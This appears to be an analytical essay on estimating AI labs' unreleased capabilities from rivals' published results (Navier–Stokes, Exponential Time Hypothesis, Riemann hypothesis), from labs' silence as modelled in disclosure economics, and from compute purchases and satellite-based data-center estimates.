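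### What the model leaves out

A single scale of capability is a fair first approximation. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on any two benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two were in different categories. Some of this correlation must arise because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. After the main component, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller one, barely distinguishable from noise, that is associated with strong results on agentic tasks and weak ones on vision and mathematics. Some specialities do last, since Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter.

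The model can allow for this if the outsider can say how closely two skills are related. Suppose A discloses a result in mathematics, and the outsider wants to estimate how good B is at hacking. If the shared components for the two skills are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.7, the weight falls from 0.76 to 0.53. A six-month surprise in mathematics then raises the estimate of B's hacking ability by 3.2 months.

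Normal distributions also make sudden jumps very rare. Suppose instead that each lab has a 5% chance of having found a private method worth ten months, on top of the ordinary variation with $u$ at 2 months. A six-month surprise at A would then raise the estimate for B by 4.0 months, and a twelve-month surprise would raise it by only 4.6, compared with 9.1 in the simple model. The larger surprise probably means that A found such a method, which would not be evidence about B. So announcements that are very large surprises may deserve less weight per month of surprise than ordinary good ones.

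Months are an imperfect unit too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can roughly rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. Measuring in months avoids part of this objection, because we need only a ranking to find when public models caught up with B. But a month in which a lab makes a breakthrough counts the same as one in which little happens. The choice of unit also affects the shape of the distribution. On a measure of the length of task a model can complete, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719, so a bell curve in months would be badly lopsided in minutes.

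In the model, $e$ is random error that averages zero. But labs choose what to disclose, so the average may well not be zero and may differ from lab to lab.

Finally, there are very few leading labs from which to estimate these variances. Hart and Jorgensen point out that two companies may not be enough to separate common information from information specific to one of them, and four labs are not much better. If someone measures four labs' levels perfectly on one date and finds a standard deviation of 2 months, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.1 to 7.5 months. With the other assumptions unchanged, $k$ could be anything from 0.22 to 0.88. Measuring the same labs again next month adds little, because most of them will be in nearly the same position.

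## What a rival's published result reveals

In an ideal test of inferring lab B's capabilities from lab A's results, A would announce a result, outsiders would guess whether B could match it, and B would later reveal what it could do when A made its announcement. No real case fits exactly, but several since 2022 come close. Most are in mathematics, where it is fairly easy to tell whether someone has solved a problem.

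### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can later develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that this never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D require only one example where it does happen, and they allow a smooth outside force.

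OpenAI started its attempt on September 1, 2026, after hearing the rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Axios reports that the rumour was about Anthropic's models, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI's researchers tried their new internal model on the six Millennium problems still open, a few other important problems, and some easier related ones.

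One of the related problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that these equations can produce a singularity even with no outside force. According to OpenAI, this made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. The researchers moved agents onto it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a singularity of the kind that versions C and D allow.

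The rumour, apparently started by the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, was exaggerated. They had found a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, but had not solved any Millennium problem. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI still believed that the pair had solved the full problem when it finished its own proof and offered to publish alongside them.

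OpenAI's researchers were right to think their model was worth trying, although the news that prompted them was wrong. The model's sudden improvement on benchmarks was a better reason to try it. An outsider could have heard the rumour but would not have seen the benchmark results. An outsider who concluded from the rumour alone that OpenAI could solve two Millennium problems would have been wrong about the number and unable to say which ones. The five problems OpenAI did not solve aren't clear failures, because OpenAI took agents off them after the Euler result.

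On November 20, ten weeks after OpenAI published its proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that was stronger than OpenAI's (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). They had already been working towards the problem and could now read OpenAI's solution, so their success doesn't show what they could have done with Claude in September.

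### Whether the pair's work influenced OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its attempt. The dispute is about whether it also learned which approach to take. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. It also reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that the team turned to outside forces, an often ignored part of the problem, after hearing about his work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the result: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

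The similar method is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams built on the same published research. Quanta Magazine traces both proofs to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a singularity in the Euler equations by 2023. They combined an infinite sequence of flows, each free of singularities. They also used an outside force that was not smooth, and making it smooth was the main step left. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found these ideas without help from Buckmaster. OpenAI also says it gave versions C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others. Anyone who worked through the official problem would have come across C and D, the forced versions.

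The agents' Euler result is better evidence that the model could do such work by itself. The agents solved the version with no outside force, and Bubeck said they used totally different methods from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The pair had not claimed to solve that version, so OpenAI could hardly have copied the answer from them. But OpenAI could have picked up techniques from them, and it has not ruled out that data from their use of its products helped train its models.

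OpenAI's model is extremely capable if it could turn a hint into a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem within four days. But the case is poor evidence that the two labs are similar enough to reach the same results separately, because one of them heard about the other's work first.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are a cleaner example. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced one on October 26. Anthropic's model had found its core algorithm on October 16. *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report, adds that the model did so without human intervention and that Anthropic's paper lists Claude as the only author. That makes the result better evidence of the model's ability than a proof for which a mathematician had supplied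 half the ideas.

Anthropic's model made its discovery on October 16, and OpenAI announced its result on October 26. But OpenAI's preprint, which Самойлова (2026) links to in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, is dated October 25, so OpenAI's model must have had the result by then and could have had it much earlier. Anthropic was therefore at most nine days ahead and may have been behind.

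The shared announcement date doesn't show that the discoveries were simultaneous either. They may have been weeks apart, because a lab with an unpublished result has a good reason to publish as soon as it hears that a rival is about to. Buckmaster and Alpöge moved up their own announcement in September after word of their progress reached OpenAI, even though Buckmaster thought one of their papers could only be described as "AI slop".

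The two refutations differed. Самойлова reports that OpenAI's proof also gives a way to predict how many solutions a logical formula has. The difference is slight evidence that neither lab copied the other.

Even so, labs working separately can reach the same result for a shared reason. In a smaller case, Seyoon Ragavan, a student at MIT, and two professors in California, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at an institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams then gave it to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ananth wasn't surprised by the overlap, since everybody had access to the model.

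Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, but by mid-October they had good reason to try the same problems. On October 5, two computer scientists posted faster algorithms for two well-known problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Researchers had conjectured for decades that such algorithms were impossible. The next day, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), a series of posts by a computer scientist at the University of Texas, describes both events. After that week, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a natural next target for any lab with a strong model, so the match probably reflects the labs' shared interests as well as their similar abilities.

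### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI separately looked for and found the weaknesses in cryptography that they announced together on December 5. Both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to respond. Aaronson's sources had already told him in the autumn that AI companies were starting to check whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic systems.

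Anyone who had seen the two refutations in October might have guessed that if one lab's model could find such a weakness, the other's could too. But the news about both labs came out together, so nobody had a chance to infer one lab's discovery from the other's announcement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a US government warning three days before the joint statement had already referred to discoveries by American "companies", in the plural.

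The labs are withholding the details, so one may have found a minor weakness months after the other found a serious one. The joint statement is therefore good evidence that both labs' models have the same kind of ability, but not that they have it to the same degree.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A result that a rival tried and failed to match would be at least as informative as these successes. The most promising candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced on November 20 that he had proved it with Claude. By December 5, no other lab appeared to have announced its own proof.

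Anthropic and OpenAI had been close to each other in their work toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's September effort included the hypothesis and did not solve it.

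In early October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that places the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function within a certain distance of the critical line, rather than on it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave for his proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. OpenAI's published work therefore seems to have helped him reach the full result six weeks later.

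Even outsiders who knew about this progress expected a much longer wait. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. The forecasters gave too little weight to the partial results, much as stock analysts do to the first report in an industry.

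Alpöge's contribution makes it harder to judge OpenAI's capabilities from this proof. He wrote that he had the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to use them, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A lab with an equally good model but no such mathematician might not have succeeded. Some of this result therefore belongs to the private component $u$, and an outsider should infer less about other labs from it than from the 3-SAT algorithm, which Claude found without help.

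Two weeks without a second proof still reveals very little about OpenAI. Once a proof is public, a rival gains little by finding another, and would struggle to show that its model hadn't learned from the first. OpenAI would have been a much better test case if it had tried the problem in the five days between Alpöge's discovery and the announcement. Alpöge made the discovery late on a Sunday night and, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, asked its chief executive whether he could announce it. Golden (2026), in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, reports that he published it that Friday, the day after the share sale.

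The nearest thing to a match came from Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. He had shown other mathematicians a different proof months earlier, but his draft of more than 900 pages is unfinished.

### What rivals knew about training methods

A published training method can mislead outsiders about which lab is ahead, because rivals may have been using it for months. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws when DeepMind published them in March 2022. Outsiders might reasonably have concluded that DeepMind had moved ahead, but they should have raised their capability estimates for all three labs and hardly changed their ranking of them.

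OpenAI reportedly made the opposite mistake with reasoning models, assuming that rivals already knew how to train them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's staff hear industry gossip and understand the technology as well as anyone, so they should have been better at judging their rivals than almost any outsider. They may have found it hard to imagine that others had missed something so useful. However, the story is second-hand, and Shlegeris doesn't say which companies OpenAI was wrong about.

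Knowledge of what doesn't work can stay private even longer. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that simply doing more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not produce massive gains. Labs have little reason to announce such disappointments, so outsiders who rely on published results tend to miss them.

OpenAI showed that its method worked when it released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, although it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. Someone who saw the preview would have been right to guess that a rival would have a comparable model within six months, but probably wrong to guess that rivals already had one, if the story about OpenAI's mistake is right.

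DeepSeek could follow so quickly partly because it already had a strong model to train further. It had released DeepSeek-V3 a month earlier, and Shlegeris recalls that the model was much better than most people expected, including staff at American labs. A lab that lacks only an idea can catch up soon after the idea becomes public. If it also lacks a good enough base model or the chips to train one, publication will help it much less. To predict who will follow, an outsider needs to know what each rival already has.

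### How much weight a match deserves

| News | Lab to judge | Could it already match the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling laws, March 2022 | OpenAI or Anthropic | Reportedly yes |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek | Probably not, but it did so 130 days later |
| Rumour about Millennium problems, September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes for one problem, with four days of heavy computing |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes |
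| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes, but perhaps not to the same degree |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |

Four of the six cases are matches, but labs almost certainly match one another less often than that, because failed attempts rarely make news.

OpenAI's October results give an idea of how large the difference could be. Aaronson reports that the company tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved 372 of them, or 9.3%. If a second lab secretly ran an equally good model on the same problems, it would also solve 372. These would be the same 372 if both models found the same problems easy, but only about 35 would match if the models' successes were unrelated. In the unrelated case, journalists could still report the 35 matches as remarkable coincidences, and nobody would hear that the second lab had failed on the other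 337 problems OpenAI solved.

Two real labs would fall somewhere in between, since some problems are easier than others for any model. In the example, a lab with an equally good model could have anything from a 9% to a 100% chance of matching a particular result. To estimate that chance, outsiders need to know how much the labs' strengths overlap as well as how strong the labs are overall.

News of a result also makes a match more likely because a rival then knows which problem to try. OpenAI's October model used about three hours of computing for each problem it solved. At that rate, trying all 4,000 problems would take around 12,000 hours, but trying the one that a rival has just solved would take about three. If B matches A after such a hint, B is clearly capable, but the match is weaker evidence that B would have found the result by itself. An outsider should therefore give more weight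 to matches where each lab had its result before hearing about the other's.

The cost of a result matters as well. If one attempt has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. A model with half that chance per attempt has a 39% chance. Someone who saw either model succeed might think it could solve such problems routinely, even though a single attempt would almost always fail. OpenAI's agents shared ideas instead of working separately, so this calculation doesn't describe the Navier–Stokes effort exactly, but the same caution applies. The proof shows what OpenAI could do for several million dollars, and a rival with an equally good model might not have paid that much.

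The October results are much better evidence of what a rival's researchers could routinely do, because they include hundreds of problems solved in about three hours each, rather than one that cost millions of dollars to solve. None of them fully solved a Millennium problem. According to Aaronson, they came from OpenAI's latest internal model without a special system of thousands of agents, and the company was considering releasing that model to paying customers within a couple of months.

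## What a lab's silence reveals

When one lab announces a result and a rival announces nothing, the rival may still be able to match it. In the first half of 2024, for example, OpenAI had a method for training reasoning models but had not announced it. Economists have worked out the conditions under which silence is a sign of bad news, and AI labs meet few of them.

### Why a seller of mediocre goods would speak up

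In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He may keep quiet but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because with seven in the box he would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they should expect an empty box.

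Economists call this unravelling. Suppose a lab's best unreleased model is zero, three or six months ahead of its best public one, and investors think each is equally likely. The lab knows its lead, can prove it without giving anything up, and wants to impress investors. If labs in all three positions stayed silent, investors would assume an average lead of three months, so a lab with a six-month lead would do better to prove it. Investors would then know that a silent lab was zero or three months ahead, and would assume an average of 1.5 months. That gives a lab with a three-month lead a reason to prove it too. Only labs with no lead stay silent, so investors can infer that a silent lab has no lead.

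Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman whose customer can always tell when he is holding something back. In a second version, the customer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favorable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact he mentioned. A lab that runs fifty benchmarks and publishes ten scores does much the same. If the weakest of the ten only equals a rival's score, outsiders should guess that the lab is level or behind on the other forty, though they rarely know how many tests a lab ran.

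Real people are less suspicious than Milgrom's customer. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders seldom find out what a lab was hiding, so they get little such feedback.

Unravelling also requires everyone to know which way the lab would like to mislead them. If a lab wants to look strong to attract investment, its silence suggests weakness, but if it wants its models to look harmless to avoid regulation, its silence about a dangerous ability suggests that they have it. Most labs have both motives, so their silence is hard to interpret.

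### When publishing helps competitors

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the harm from telling competitors something useful. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, gives a simple version. Let $x$ be a lab's lead in months, and let $c$ be the cost of disclosing it, also expressed in months of lead. The lab discloses only if $x - c$ is more than the lead investors assume when it says nothing. The threshold $T$, at which the lab doesn't mind either way, satisfies:

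$$T - c = E[x \mid x \le T]$$

The right-hand side is the average lead of the labs that stay silent. If every lead from zero to six months is equally likely, this average is $T/2$, so $T = 2c$. Labs less than two months ahead stay silent if $c$ is one month, and labs less than four months ahead stay silent if $c$ is two months. If $c$ is three months or more, no lab discloses, so silence provides no information about a lab's lead.

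In this model, the labs with the biggest leads are the last to stop disclosing, because disclosure harms every lab equally. In reality, a lab's best results may be the ones that rivals most want to copy. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone else into harming the firm, so the firm may disclose only news that is moderately good. Similarly, a lab might publish its steady progress but hide a breakthrough that would alarm regulators or show rivals how to copy it.

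A lab may also hide a strong result because publishing it would be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are still withholding the details of the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

Publishing hurts a lab more if rivals can use the news. A lab can fairly safely publish a proof that relied on one gifted mathematician, but not a simple training trick. So labs have the most reason to hide results that would show what their rivals could soon do. The harm from publishing can also shrink over time, as Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*. Once rivals have found the trick themselves, the lab has little left to protect, so its silence may only be a delay.

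### When the lab may have no news

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers also withhold news that competitors couldn't use. One of his answers is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so they can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has nothing to report.

To see the effect, go back to the lab that is zero, three or six months ahead, with free disclosure, but suppose there is only a 50% chance that it has tested its model. An untested model is three months ahead on average. If labs that find no lead keep quiet, the expected lead of a silent lab is:

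$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 2.25 \text{ months}$$

A lab that finds a three-month lead still discloses it, because investors expect a silent lab to have a lead of only 2.25 months. A lab that finds no lead stays silent, so investors overrate it by 2.25 months. One in four silent labs has found no lead, and the rest haven't tested. If the chance of testing were 90%, investors would expect a silent lab to have a lead of only 0.75 months.

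In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) fitted a more elaborate model to managers' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that silent managers had information 24% of the time, and that managers who had information withheld it 17% of the time. These estimates depend on the model being right, and Smith points out that models of this type can't explain how often managers volunteer bad news, which they may do to avoid lawsuits or build a reputation for candor.

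Smith also doubts that managers could lack worthwhile information about their own earnings. It is much more realistic to assume that an AI lab lacks such information about its models' capabilities. Before OpenAI tried the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, it was silent because it didn't know what its model could do. Silence is therefore better evidence about what a lab knows than about what its models can do.

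Dye's model also implies that, if the possible news follows a normal distribution, a lab that everyone knows is strong is no more likely to disclose than one that everyone knows is weak, because investors already expect more of the strong lab. A lab that publishes less than its rivals may simply have fewer results it can prove.

### When rivals have to publish

A company has less reason to publish if outsiders can learn about it from its peers. *When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) tested this on private companies in Germany. The law required limited-liability firms to publish their accounts but exempted firms whose owners had unlimited liability. Only 5–10% of the firms covered by the rule complied until the government started enforcing it in 2007, when compliance rose above 90%.

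After the reform, the share of limited-liability firms whose accounts were available from Germany's largest credit bureau rose by 68%, while the share for other firms fell by 43%. The bureau may have stopped asking the other firms for their accounts because it could estimate their figures from those of similar companies. Breuer and colleagues therefore also examined what limited-liability firms published themselves. Firms above a size threshold had to publish much more than those just below it. Firms just above the threshold published 65% more text per reader than predicted without the stricter rule, and firms just below it published 35% less. By this estimate, firms publish about 5% less when regulated peers publish 10% more.

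The predictions came from much larger companies, so they may be unreliable for small ones. However, a comparison that doesn't rely on them showed a greater difference between firms on either side of the line in industries where companies' fortunes moved together, which is where one firm's accounts should reveal most about another.

*Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* found a similar pattern in 5,035 clinical trials by American drug companies. A company was less likely to publish its results, or to publish them on time, if its peers had already published results on the same disease. An AI lab may likewise go quiet about a problem after a rival has solved it.

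If a rule required only some labs to report on their unreleased models, the others might therefore volunteer less. The new reports would help outsiders estimate the shared component of capability, but outsiders would lose information about the exempt labs' private components, which rivals' reports can't supply. Outsiders should also be cautious about inferring anything from an exempt lab's silence if it begins just after such a rule takes effect.

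When companies compete for ratings, requiring some to disclose information can lead others to disclose it too. Keeve's *Disclosure Spillovers Through ESG Ratings* studied a 2017 British rule that made some firms publish their gender pay gaps. Exempt firms became more likely to publish theirs if their ratings for social and environmental performance were similar to those of firms covered by the rule. Labs might respond the same way if the required figures fed into a public ranking that customers cared about.

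### The physicists who stopped publishing

Silence can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, as the Nuclear Museum records. During the war Flerov served as an air force lieutenant and kept up with uranium research when he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly in foreign journals before the war, had disappeared. The Linda Hall Library reports that the gap lasted two years and covered England, the United States and Germany. Flerov concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

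Flerov could draw this conclusion only because he knew how often such papers used to appear. Many authors had also stopped together, so something must have affected them all. One physicist may fall ill or lose interest, but if each of ten had a 20% chance of stopping for personal reasons, the chance that all ten would do so is about one in ten million.

Flerov had seen recent foreign journals from which only the nuclear articles were missing, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. That ruled out a general wartime collapse of publishing as the explanation, but the war might still have moved nuclear physicists to other military work.

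Flerov was right that Britain and the United States were working on a bomb, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how far they had got. The Soviet government also had better evidence. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes intelligence reports of British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941. It is hard to know how much Flerov's letters added.

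### Putting a number on silence

To judge a lab's silence, an outsider can compare how likely it would be with and without the capability in question:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{capability})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no capability})}$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the lab has the capability by this ratio gives the new odds.

If silence means only that the lab hasn't announced the capability, the likelihood ratio is the probability of silence if the lab has the capability, divided by the probability of silence if it doesn't. An honest lab never announces a capability it lacks, so the denominator is 1. The numerator is the probability that the release lag is longer than the silence so far, so the ratio can't be more than 1.

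Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab had some ability on January 1. In the past, half of the lab's results came out within three months, half of the rest in the next three, and so on. After one month, silence is 0.79 times as likely if the lab had the ability as if it did not, so the estimate falls only to 44%. After six months this ratio is 0.25, and the estimate is 20%. But if there is an even chance that the lab never tested for the ability, the ratio after six months is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.63, and the estimate is 38%. Even 38% may be too low, because outsiders can measure delays only for results that eventually came out.

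The ratio can be more than 1 if the lab has also stopped publishing the ordinary results that it would otherwise have continued to share, as the physicists had. Suppose a lab has posted about its models' hacking skills once a month on average, at irregular intervals, and then posts nothing on the subject for four months. An outsider had put the chance of a major secret advance at 20%, and makes these assumptions:

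- A gap this long would arise by luck 1.8% of the time ($e^{-4}$).
- There is a 10% chance that the lab stopped for some unrelated reason, such as a reorganization.
- If the lab has made a major advance, there is a 40% chance that it went quiet on purpose. Otherwise it would behave as usual.

Without an advance, the chance of silence is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.018 = 12%. With one, it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.12 = 47%. The ratio is about 4, which raises the estimate from 20% to 50%. The other rows of the table change one assumption each:

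| What the lab did | Chance of silence with an advance | Chance of silence without one | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to post monthly, still posts on other subjects | 47% | 12% | 4.0 | 50% |
| Used to post once a year, still posts on other subjects | 85% | 74% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Used to post monthly, has stopped posting on everything | 71% | 51% | 1.4 | 26% |

The last row assumes a 50% probability that a lab that stops posting on everything did so for an unrelated reason, such as a new publishing policy. Waiting longer than four months would hardly help if the lab used to post monthly, because chance is already an unlikely explanation for the silence by then.

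An outsider can count a lab's posts but has to guess the chance that a lab goes quiet on purpose, and the estimate depends heavily on that guess. If that chance were 10% instead of 40%, the estimate in the first row would be 31%.

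## What compute purchases reveal

A lab can hide its models more easily than the chips and electricity it buys. Suppliers report their sales, companies going public have to disclose their large contracts, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of a data center. Outsiders use this evidence to estimate a lab's computing power, or compute, and then try to work out what models the lab could have trained.

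Getting from a purchase to a capability takes several steps, and most of the good evidence is about the first few:

| Step | What outsiders can observe | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or power | Company filings, suppliers' sales, satellite images, power permits | Which chips are installed and running |
| H100-equivalents | Published chip specifications | How well the chips work in practice |
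| Share a lab controls | Some contracts and statements | How a parent company or cloud provider divides its chips |
| Share used for training | Occasional reports of spending | The split between customers, experiments and final training runs |
| Total training computation | Details that some developers publish | The length and size of secret runs |
| Efficiency of the methods | Published methods and downloadable models | Methods the lab keeps to itself |
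| Test performance | Scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models |

### From dollars and megawatts to chips

Anthropic had to disclose its compute spending when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to \$567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent \$5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had committed to spend at least \$542 billion more. Two weeks later, an amended filing listed \$900.9 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic's \$900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The useful figure for judging Anthropic's next models is the \$70.7 billion of that total due in the year after September 30, 2026, which is about three times the annual rate of spending in the second quarter.

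Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its equipment purchases are a poor guide to how much it has. It spent \$482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed by the end of June for future capacity came to about \$321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts \$482 Million of Capex Next to \$321.4 Billion* (2026). Outsiders have to look for its chips at the companies that own them, which also have other customers.

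Estimating the number of chips from spending requires a price, and prices change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% between January and May 2026. Electrical power can be a better starting point, because manufacturers publish how much power their chips use.

Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented,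 so a stock of Huawei chips is probably less useful for training than its H100-equivalent total suggests.

### How much each lab has

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips AI labs were renting or using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned them. It called the estimates tentative.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its own statement of its power capacity |
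| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | A rival's memo, cloud bills, one large Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two data centers in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear; perhaps just under half of Google's 4 million | Google's purchases and statements about its cloud business |
| Meta's AI lab | Unclear; part of Meta's 2.3 million | Meta's purchases |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these figures, using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and assuming a mix of older and newer ones. If OpenAI counted power for whole buildings, including cooling, the true number could be up to 30% lower.

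Spending provides a check on the chip estimates. News reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at \$16 billion. If its stock of chips grew at a steady rate from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during the year, the average was about 900,000, and OpenAI paid roughly \$2 an hour for each. That is a believable rental price, so the two methods agree fairly well. Neither method counts the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add another 25%.

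The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. But Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would pay for only about 700,000 at OpenAI's prices. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that the Amazon chips it uses are cheap but need more power. The 1.4-gigawatt figure is also OpenAI's guess about a rival, so it may be biased.

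Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but its purchases reveal less about its lab than OpenAI's do. It had about five million H100-equivalents, or four million in operation if installation takes three months. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini models for companies and rents chips to outsiders. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as video recommendations. Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

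A similar problem applies to Meta. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Meta then shifted towards advanced AI and started renting chips from other companies, so that estimate is out of date.

### Counting cooling towers at Horinger

Researchers often have to rely on satellite images to study Chinese data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat these could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Almost identical buildings in another part of the campus had few cooling towers, so they concluded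 that those buildings probably didn't hold powerful AI chips.

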